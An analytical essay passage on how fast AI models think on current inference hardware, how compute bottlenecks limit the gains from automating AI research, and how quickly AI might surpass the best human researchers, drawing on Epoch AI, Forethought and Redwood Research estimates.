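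An even larger model can run faster still if a company uses enough silicon. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), a digest of a Cerebras engineering post, reports that Cerebras runs Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about 3 trillion weights, at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second. Cerebras spreads the model over 59 wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in turn, and each hop between them takes 2 microseconds, so the hops add only about 0.12 milliseconds per token. With one user, the wafers would be idle most of the time, so Cerebras sends other users' requests through close behind. Cerebras also serves Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a hundredth as many weights, at 1,500 tokens per second, according to SnipVote's *Qwen 3.8 27B available on Cerebras at 1500 tokens/s* (2026).

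*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) also describes a way to reach this speed with less power per token. AMD chips read the prompts, and Cerebras's wafers only write the answers. A model already has the whole prompt, so it can read many tokens at a time, which ordinary chips do well. The company says that splitting the work produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed for each user.

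Other designers save space and power by giving up flexibility. Etched, a California startup, announced a chip in 2024 that would run only Transformers. The company advertised more than 500,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-weight model, but that was the total output of an eight-chip server, so we can't tell from it how fast the model would think for any one user.

The Toronto startup Taalas went further and built a single model into the circuit. Its HC1 chip doesn't need to fetch weights from memory, because the weights are part of the wiring. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares this with about 2,000 on Cerebras and 600 on Groq for the same model. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to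 16,000 for ordinary questions in the public demonstration. The reporter also asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life and got a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

### The cost of building a model into a chip

Llama 3.1 8B produced the outline quickly, but it could not have written a good book. The model dates from July 2024, and Willison (2026), in *20th February 2026*, notes that Taalas compressed it aggressively, to a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights. Taalas started in 2023 and showed its first chip in February 2026, when far better models were available. The chip's owners can't load those models onto it.

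Taalas says later chips will be quicker to make. CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change for a new model, and that preparing the new version takes about two months. Taalas's second chip is for models of around 20 billion weights. At that many weights per chip, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 150 chips, each with a different part of the model in its wiring. That may be possible, but nobody has shown it working.

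Even two months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Cerebras announced its GPT-5.6 Sol service on August 13, 2026. Less than three months later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the record held by OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Cerebras can load a new model onto the wafers it already has, but a company whose chips had GPT-5.6 Sol built into their wiring would have to buy new chips or keep running the old model.

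A company that uses AI to improve its AI has even more reason to avoid fixed chips, because they become obsolete sooner when the research goes well. It could still use them for routine work where a very fast, mediocre model is good enough. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to use its chips alongside general-purpose ones. In July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that general-purpose chips would keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026).

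### How many times faster than a person?

Forecasts often describe an AI as thinking at, say, 50 times human speed, which requires some way of comparing tokens with human thought. A simple way is to use the speed of speech. People talk at about 150 words per minute, or a little over three tokens per second, so GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second would be about 225 times as fast. But people also do plenty of thinking without words. For example, an engineer can see what is wrong with a graph much faster than she can explain it.

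Whole tasks are probably a better guide. If the 500,000 tokens in the research test that Chan and colleagues used replaced eight hours of human work, a person works at the equivalent of about 17 tokens per second, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 43 times as fast. The table shows the results of both conversions for the speeds above.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed, by tasks | Multiple of human speed, by speech |
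|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, ordinary service | about 70 | 4 | 20 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 9 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 43 | 225 |
| Kimi K3 on Cerebras | 1,000–2,000 | 57–115 | 300–600 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | about 17,000 | 980 | 5,100 |

The figures in both columns could be off by a factor of several. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol between 4 and 430 times human speed. Many of the test's tasks took people less than eight hours, which would lower the multiple. If a model learned to solve the same tasks in half as many tokens, the multiple would double on the same hardware. The conversion must also vary between kinds of work, since a researcher might write a page of routine code in ten minutes but spend an afternoon on one sentence of a hypothesis.

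AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* measures speed by finished tasks, which avoids the problem and is closer to what a company cares about. But nobody can work out this speed from a chip's specifications, because an agent also spends time waiting for programs to run. The fastest models in the table are also the least able to do research. For models near the frontier, a multiple in the tens is a sensible guess for how fast today's best hardware lets them think, and a few hundred is possible.

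### More agents at the same speed

The capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly, but this mainly allows more copies, not faster ones. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, while their raw computing power had grown only 2.6 times. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from chips doing more agent work per unit of computing power. Epoch AI built a separate index to measure this because, as Bogaart and colleagues explain, raw computing power alone can badly understate how much better a new chip is at running models.

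Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could support. They derive the number of chips from forecasts of memory shipments, since memory limits AI chip production, and multiply it by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That would take about a quarter as many agents, because an agent running around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times a full-time job. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye count only hours, and mention separately that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality. Slow data centre construction could also delay the use of some chips.

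How many agents the chips can support depends heavily on what the agents are doing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's stock of two recent Nvidia systems could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, running a model like Kimi K2.6. At 50 tokens per second each, that would be enough for 10 million to 400 million agents. The range is fortyfold because the estimate depends on how much text each agent has to keep in memory. An agent halfway through a long research project takes up far more of the hardware than one answering a short question.

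## How much research does faster thinking buy?

Even if hardware lets an AI think 50 times as fast as a person, it won't finish research projects 50 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. The value of extra speed depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for experiments, and on whether the AI can reduce that wait.

### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only one part of a process gets faster. Suppose a project takes a human researcher 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and coding and 40 spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks and codes 50 times as fast does that part in 1.2 days. The waiting still takes 40 days, so the project takes 41.2 days and is about 2.4 times as fast overall. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the human's time and the rest of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes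 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times as fast.

Now suppose the AI also halves the waiting by making better choices. It might skip experiments whose results would change nothing, test ideas on smaller models, or stop a run once it has clearly failed. The project then finishes in 21.2 days, which is about 4.7 times as fast as the original.

| Thinking speed | Project speed with 40 days of waiting | Project speed with 20 days of waiting |
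|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 times human | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 times human | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 5 |

In the middle column, the speedup can't exceed 2.5 however fast the AI thinks, unless it also makes better choices. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in thinking speed. Going from 50 to 500 times human speed would save about one day out of 41, so a company with today's fastest hardware would gain little on this project from a chip ten times faster. Better choices help a fast thinker more than a slow one. If they halve the waiting, a human's project becomes 25% faster, but the 50-times-faster AI's project becomes almost twice as fast.

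The example is too simple in at least two ways. First, a fast AI could work on other projects while an experiment runs, as human researchers do, although these would join the same queue if the chips were already busy. Second, it could use the time to think harder about what to run next. During 40 days of waiting, an AI at 50 times human speed has the equivalent of 2,000 days to think, or about five and a half years. If five years of thought leads to much better experiments than a week does, speed can produce some of the gains in the right-hand column. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post tentatively expects the returns to thinking longer about an experiment to fall quite sharply, and nobody has measured them near this scale.

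### Why copies are worth less than speed

Copies face the same wait for experiments, and they also have trouble dividing up the thinking. Suppose a company's training code has gone through 1,000 changes since it last worked, and one of them introduced a fault. A researcher can find it in at most ten checks by checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. If each check takes a human an hour of careful reading, one researcher at ten times human speed finishes in an hour.

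Ten copies at human speed can check ten versions at once. Three rounds of checks narrow the suspect versions from 1,000 to about 91, then to nine, then to one, so the search takes three hours. The copies run 28 checks in total, compared with the fast researcher's ten, because they have to start each round before seeing one another's results, while the fast researcher can use each result to choose the next check.

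The comparison changes if each check is an experiment that takes a day on the chips, however fast anyone thinks. The fast researcher then needs ten days, while the copies need only three. But the copies use 28 days of chip time, compared with the fast researcher's ten, so they are a good choice only if the company has chips to spare.

Uncoordinated copies can waste far more than this. Another commenter on the post suggests that 1,000 AI research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Economists usually represent this duplication with an exponent, λ, between zero and one. If λ is 0.4, which a reply in the same discussion describes as about the harshest value in use, 50 times as many workers do about five times as much (50 to the power 0.4 is 4.8), while the same workers running 50 times faster would still do 50 times as much. Tadepalli, however, applies λ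 to total research output and treats more efficient AI as a larger population of researchers, so λ reduces the gain from a speed-up as much as the gain from extra copies.

### Can more thinking replace chips?

Amdahl's law treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but a lab with plenty of researchers and few chips would plan its work differently. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

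The usual formula, with equal weight on both inputs, gives research output as (½*K*^*p* + ½*L*^*p*)^(1/*p*), where *K* is computing power, *L* is labour and *p* = (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose a company has the same chips but 900 times as much labour. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so output rises 30 times. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*), and output almost doubles.

| σ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
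|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 | 30 | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 300 | no limit |

The economist Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a project's parts in the same way as the σ = 0.5 formula. If a project is half thinking and half waiting, faster thinking can at most double its speed, which is the ceiling in that row.

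The σ = 0.7 row comes from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The essay argues that these are a weak guide to AI research, because the studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and a company with automated researchers could change it a thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if everyone at their company became as good as its best employee, and their median answer was six times. AI researchers can also learn much more from tiny models than a factory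 can from building tiny washing machines.

Forethought concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Those are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but the conclusion also relies on judging a ceiling below ten to be implausible, which comes close to assuming the answer. Tadepalli uses a lower baseline of 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83, but for a different kind of substitution, namely how far progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. That model also leaves out the chips that experiments need.

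### What AI companies' spending suggests

The only direct estimate for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by giving each employee much more computing power, σ must be high.

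They ran the calculation in two ways. With computing power as the input, they found σ = 2.58, which means labour can very easily replace chips. The second version instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments comparable in size to its largest training runs, and gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this version extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

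A made-up example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. Computing power per researcher has risen by the square of the fall in price, so σ is 2. But suppose frontier training runs also use 100 times as much computing power as before. Each researcher can then run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much, because it uses 100 times the computing power at a tenth of the price. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite the tenfold rise in their price, so σ is 0.

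Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. Their only figure for research computing comes from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumption matters most for the frontier-experiments version, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They say that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements.

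They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The frontier-experiments estimate stays near or below zero throughout, but the other estimate is less stable than that description suggests. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating computing prices. When σ is below 1, labour can no longer fully make up for a lack of chips.

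The choice between the versions depends on whether researchers need experiments near the frontier. Many useful ideas carry over from small models to large ones, but others don't. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. Models that small might have been too weak to show whether an idea worked. On the other side, Forethought observes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

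A company short of chips could also train its models with less computation than it has available, so that it can run many experiments at close to full size. In a hypothetical example from a reply to the commenter, an automated lab uses about a thousandth of the computation it could. By the reply's estimate, this would sacrifice the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which might be worthwhile if research then went many times faster.

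Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing limits mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and suggest how AI companies could get better evidence. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

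### What a very slow company would achieve

Greenblatt and Lifland try to answer the question without data by imagining SlowCorp, a company with much less labour than today's companies. They compare it with an ordinary future AI company and an automated one.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
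| Quality of staff | all at today's median | today's mix | all among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

All three companies have the same total computing power, and their numbers of chips differ only to make up for the different lengths of time. Readers are supposed to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its experiments over so many chips.

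SlowCorp would presumably get much less done. The post guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and it adds even more staff, so it should bring a similar gain. On this basis, the post estimates that full automation would speed up progress in algorithms by at least roughly ten times, with a best guess of 20.

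Anyone who thinks a fiftyfold slowdown would cripple a lab but a fiftyfold speed-up would hardly help it has to explain why the benefits of speed run out right at the speed of human thought. The post imagines aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times more slowly. They could look at a company like NormalCorp and argue, just as confidently, that its researchers think so fast they would soon run short of computing power.

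A commenter on the post answers this well. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every employee and no time for a normal large training run, which takes longer than a week. It would do terribly, but largely because people developed today's methods for today's mix of labour and chips. If AI research had always had so little labour, researchers would have automated the routine tuning of experiments long ago and learned to finish big training runs in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, and guesses about AutomatedCorp should be based on this smaller gap. The commenter has no idea how large it would be.

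The post addresses part of this objection by noting that the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, so today's mix can't be the only one that works. The commenter replies that this growth was gradual and the field adapted along the way, but accepts that AutomatedCorp would also have plenty of time to adapt. The objection therefore weakens the figures of ten and 20 more than it weakens the general idea that a lot more labour would speed up research considerably.

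### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine their company replacing every employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. If thinking 30 times as fast counts the same as having 30 times as many workers, the company would have 900 times as much labour.

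The report's summary is that AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times faster. The individual answers were as follows.

| Researcher | Expected progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 10 |
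| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Most of them said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so adding a lot of labour wouldn't help enormously. Another thought the work might be hard to divide among so many researchers, who could make more work for each other through code review.

They disagreed most about how much the company could gain from using its experiments better. One said designing experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at choosing them. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that the copies might find more of them. The researcher who expected a twentyfold speed-up thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible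 could make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, while the researcher with the lowest overall estimates put the same gain at 5%.

These disagreements are about quality, but the scenario made the copies no cleverer than the people they replaced, so any better choices would have to come from having more time to think. The researchers also saw some work that needs few experiments and where labour is scarcer than chips, such as writing better instructions for existing models or training specialised versions of them.

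The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents were writing most of the code at these companies. Even if all five answers were well informed, they would not settle much, because they imply values of σ that span most of the range economists were already debating. In the equal-weights formula, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour implies a σ of 0.5, and a twentyfold gain implies about 0.93.

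### Jones's model of research tasks

Jones's model separates how good an AI is from how much of the job it can do. In the model, research consists of many tasks. Machines do some and people do the rest, and a lab divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The tasks are complements, so poor performance on one holds back the whole project.

Suppose a lab spends a third of its budget on machine tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts a speedup of 1.5 times from removing a third of the work. Moving the saved third of the budget to the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes, even infinite intelligence would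 make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

Having AI take over more of the human work makes a much bigger difference. An infinitely good AI would make progress four times faster if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times faster if it took over 90%. For progress to be ten times faster, AI has to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. To reach that speed with 60% of the tasks, it has to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, but with 80% it only has to be about ten times as productive.

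The choice of σ also matters a great deal here. Jones draws on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found a typical value of about 0.5, though it measured how researchers' contributions combine in teams, not how people combine with machines. Jones also gives the example of inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis in economics, which would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much, because they still have to do the rest of the research.

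A human-level research AI, as defined here, can already do all the human tasks, so experiments are the main remaining limit. Suppose experiments take half of an AI company's research budget, and AI makes everything else free. With σ = 0.5, Jones's formula gives a fourfold gain. The pace of research doubles because half the burden disappears, then doubles again because the company spends the savings on twice as many chips. If there are no more chips to buy, the company gets the first doubling but can go faster only by learning more from each experiment.

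## How hard is it to surpass the best human researchers?

A company that can't get more chips has to learn more from each experiment, and eventually that takes an AI with better judgement than the best people in the field. If the human level is only one point on a long scale, an AI that reaches it may soon pass it. But current systems learn much of what they know from people, so it isn't obvious that they can keep getting better at research once there is nobody better to learn from.

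### Brains have limits that computers lack

A human brain has to fit inside a baby's skull at birth and run on the energy a person can get from food. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, it makes up 2% of body weight and burns 20% of the energy a person uses at rest. That is about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts.

Evolution also had little time to improve the human capacity for science. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that a brain suited to the African savannah could also invent computers and rockets. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first animal capable of science were also about as good at it as anything could be. Byrnes lists possible improvements, including more neurons, more speed, more interest in ideas than in gossip,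 and copies that pool what they have learned.

The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues in the Scientific American article that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Communication already uses four-fifths of the human cortex's energy, and connecting neurons gets harder as a brain grows. Computers have a similar problem, since a model split across many chips spends more of its time exchanging results. But a company can give a computer thousands of times as much energy as a body can give a brain, so the returns need not run out at the same level of ability. AI researchers better than the best humans are therefore probably possible, though this doesn't show how much work it would take to build one.

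### Do similar brains make the step small?

Einstein's brain was much more like an ordinary person's than like a mouse's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes other kinds of mind. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that some people conclude from this that AI developers will cross that distance with very little effort.

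In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) thinks this is a mistake. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, but some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could mend in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, unlike a home-made car that reaches the same low speed. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then less able people are like the broken rocket cars, and a human-level AI is like the home-made one.

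A commenter asked whether developers might quickly build better versions of the same AI design. Grace replied that it would be strange for a project with many people to have a good design but only broken examples of it. This may not be so strange, since AI companies often improve an existing model considerably by training it further. Still, Grace's argument removes a reason to think the step to superhuman research is easy, but gives no reason to think it is hard.

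### How long AI took to pass people at other tasks

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks. The figures below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the group's shorter summaries.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
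|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The starting dates are rough. As *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, developers tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows exactly when those programs passed beginners.

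A human-level research AI has already covered most of the range of human ability, so progress near and beyond the top of that range is more relevant. In chess, the highest rating any person had achieved by July 2020 was 2882. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by July 2020, or 47 points a year. Progress did not slow when programs reached the human level. In Go, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a newer version could beat that one in 89 games out of 100.

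The decades in the table also include the time people needed to invent good methods and build fast enough chips. Once DeepMind had both, one program, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of training. If the method that produces a human-level research AI keeps working beyond that level, surpassing the best human researchers could resemble those 25 hours more than the 30 years before them.

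*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives another reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware made a chess program only 30 to 60 points stronger, whereas a very rough calculation suggests that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. An AI that thinks more as people do might gain as much from extra hardware.

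AI has also improved much faster on technical and scientific tests than it did at chess. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) puts people and models on the same scale. On its trend line, the best models passed average people in December 2022, well-educated people from other fields in February 2024, and experts in May 2025. The gap between experts and top performers, such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is twice the gap between the educated non-experts and experts. AI is projected to reach the top performers in October 2027, less than five years after it passed average people.

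These tests measure only part of what a researcher does, and most of the human groups have two to four scores each. The group's later study, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates skills. Models do better than every human group on scientific knowledge, but those tests mostly reward broad recall. On one chemistry test, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On long practical tasks such as freelance projects, the best models had only just caught up with educated non-experts by the summer of 2026. On abstract puzzles, they were still behind the experts.

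### Why research may be harder to learn than Go

AI research provides much less feedback to learn from than Go does. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and each game ended with a clear winner. A lab that runs 500 experiments a year would need almost 10,000 years to get as many results, and it would learn less from each one. If a change to a model raises its score by one point, and scores vary by about a point from run to run, the lab can't tell from one experiment whether the change helped. Feedback on research taste is even slower, because a good choice of question may take years to produce results. It is also unreliable, because a bad choice can succeed by luck.

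Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and much of research consists of such tasks.

Human examples let a language model avoid some of this slow learning, but training a model to predict what a competent researcher would write doesn't reward it for a better idea that the researcher would never have had. Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, and that existing human knowledge is therefore a natural ceiling for them. The ceiling may matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and training can reward a model for finding one that no person has written. It could still be near the human level for work that only humans can judge.

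Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more as the human brain does. Nobody yet knows how to build one, but the brain shows that such a learning method exists. This AI would have to reach human understanding without copying human text. Byrnes argues that whatever got it that far would take it further with little extra effort, much as AlphaZero surpassed the best players through the same training that had brought it to their level. He guesses that people would need no more than 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence.

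AI 2027 assumes that a similar step takes millions of person-years. In one month of that scenario, 330,000 AI researchers work at 57 times human speed, which comes to about 1.6 million person-years. An AI 2027 author replied to Byrnes that this count is misleading if extra copies help much less than extra speed. If the 330,000 copies achieve only as much as 100 copies running 50 times faster than they do, the month is equivalent to about 240 years of work by a 100-person team, or 24,000 person-years. The author still thought the step would need at least thousands of person-years, because people already put hundreds or perhaps low thousands into frontier AI each year and the remaining gap looks larger than one year's progress.

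The two sides also disagree about whether language models can learn deep new ideas after training. In a discussion of his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines an experiment that nobody has run, in which a model trains on text that never mentions linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then reads textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because its weights stay fixed, whereas a student's brain changes over weeks of study. The model would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts afresh each time it produces a token. A commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations that are easier to use than the textbook, and that training could reward it for writing good ones. The commenter also doubted that AI research currently needs new concepts as deep as linear algebra.

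If Byrnes is right, a company whose research AI is a language model could get stuck near the human level until somebody has a new idea. After that, the step to something much better might be very short.

### What a tenfold gain in effective compute buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify the step beyond top human researchers if existing methods keep working. He starts with AIs that match those researchers and asks what a company gains when better software increases its effective compute tenfold. He guesses that it gets three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession.

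A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people in a group differ. In a field of two million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is roughly five SDs above. Greenblatt assumes the company begins with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. Only a factor of five in that speed comes from faster thinking. The rest comes from working all hours, coordinating better and handing easier work to quicker models.

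| Tenfold gains | Copies | Speed | Equivalent human workers | Ability compared with the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50× | 1 million | 0.5 SD below |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63× | 3.8 million | 0.7 SD above |
| 3 | 540,000 | 98× | 53 million | 3.1 SD above |
| 6 | 15 million | 191× | 2.8 billion | 6.7 SD above |

Greenblatt rounds the figures in the last row up to 20 million copies and 4 billion workers. His median guess is six tenfold gains in the first year after AI takes over all AI research.

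On these numbers, the AI would match the best human researcher after a 2.6-fold increase in effective compute and be one standard deviation ahead after an 18-fold increase. Greenblatt estimates that AI progress from all sources is equivalent to about a 15-fold increase per year, so even if progress didn't accelerate, the AI would be clearly better than any human researcher after roughly a year.

After six tenfold gains, the AI would be about 11 SDs above the median of its field. The best person out of 500 Earths would be at six SDs, and the best out of 400,000 Earths at seven. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends between seven and nine SDs, so no number of Earths would produce this AI's equal. He also considers a more cautious assumption, that each tenfold gain moves the AI up the rankings by a factor of 20. Six gains would then make it as good as the best researcher out of about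 six million Earths. Greenblatt considers this rate too slow above the human level, because the best Go program possible today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mainly from test scores. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and its scores were higher by between 0.5 SDs on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each used roughly ten times as much effective compute as the model before and did about one SD better in programming and mathematics contests.

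Greenblatt also uses brain size, which correlates weakly with IQ. People with brains 12% larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher. It takes about 20 increases of 12% to make a brain ten times as large, which implies a gain of six SDs. He gives this less weight than the tests, partly because good health may separately lead to larger brains and higher scores, but it still raises his estimate.

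The evidence from tests has a weakness, since exams and contests have answers that someone can mark. If research taste is harder to train than calculus, a tenfold gain will improve it less. Greenblatt allows for very large errors, and notes that being six standard deviations better than the best human may not help much in fields where extra ability stops being useful.

He later added a company that put all its effort into quality would get only slightly more of it, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per tenfold gain. Many software improvements make a model faster or cheaper to run without making it more capable, so the company gets extra copies and speed with little extra effort.

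### How much are better researchers worth?

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who models the effects of automated AI research, estimates how much better researchers would speed up progress by extrapolating from a small improvement that people can observe. Suppose that researchers one standard deviation (SD) better than average achieve as much as three times as many average ones, and that tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that every further SD also multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5. If that holds, the method works even if no number of average people could equal a genius, which Davidson accepts may be true.

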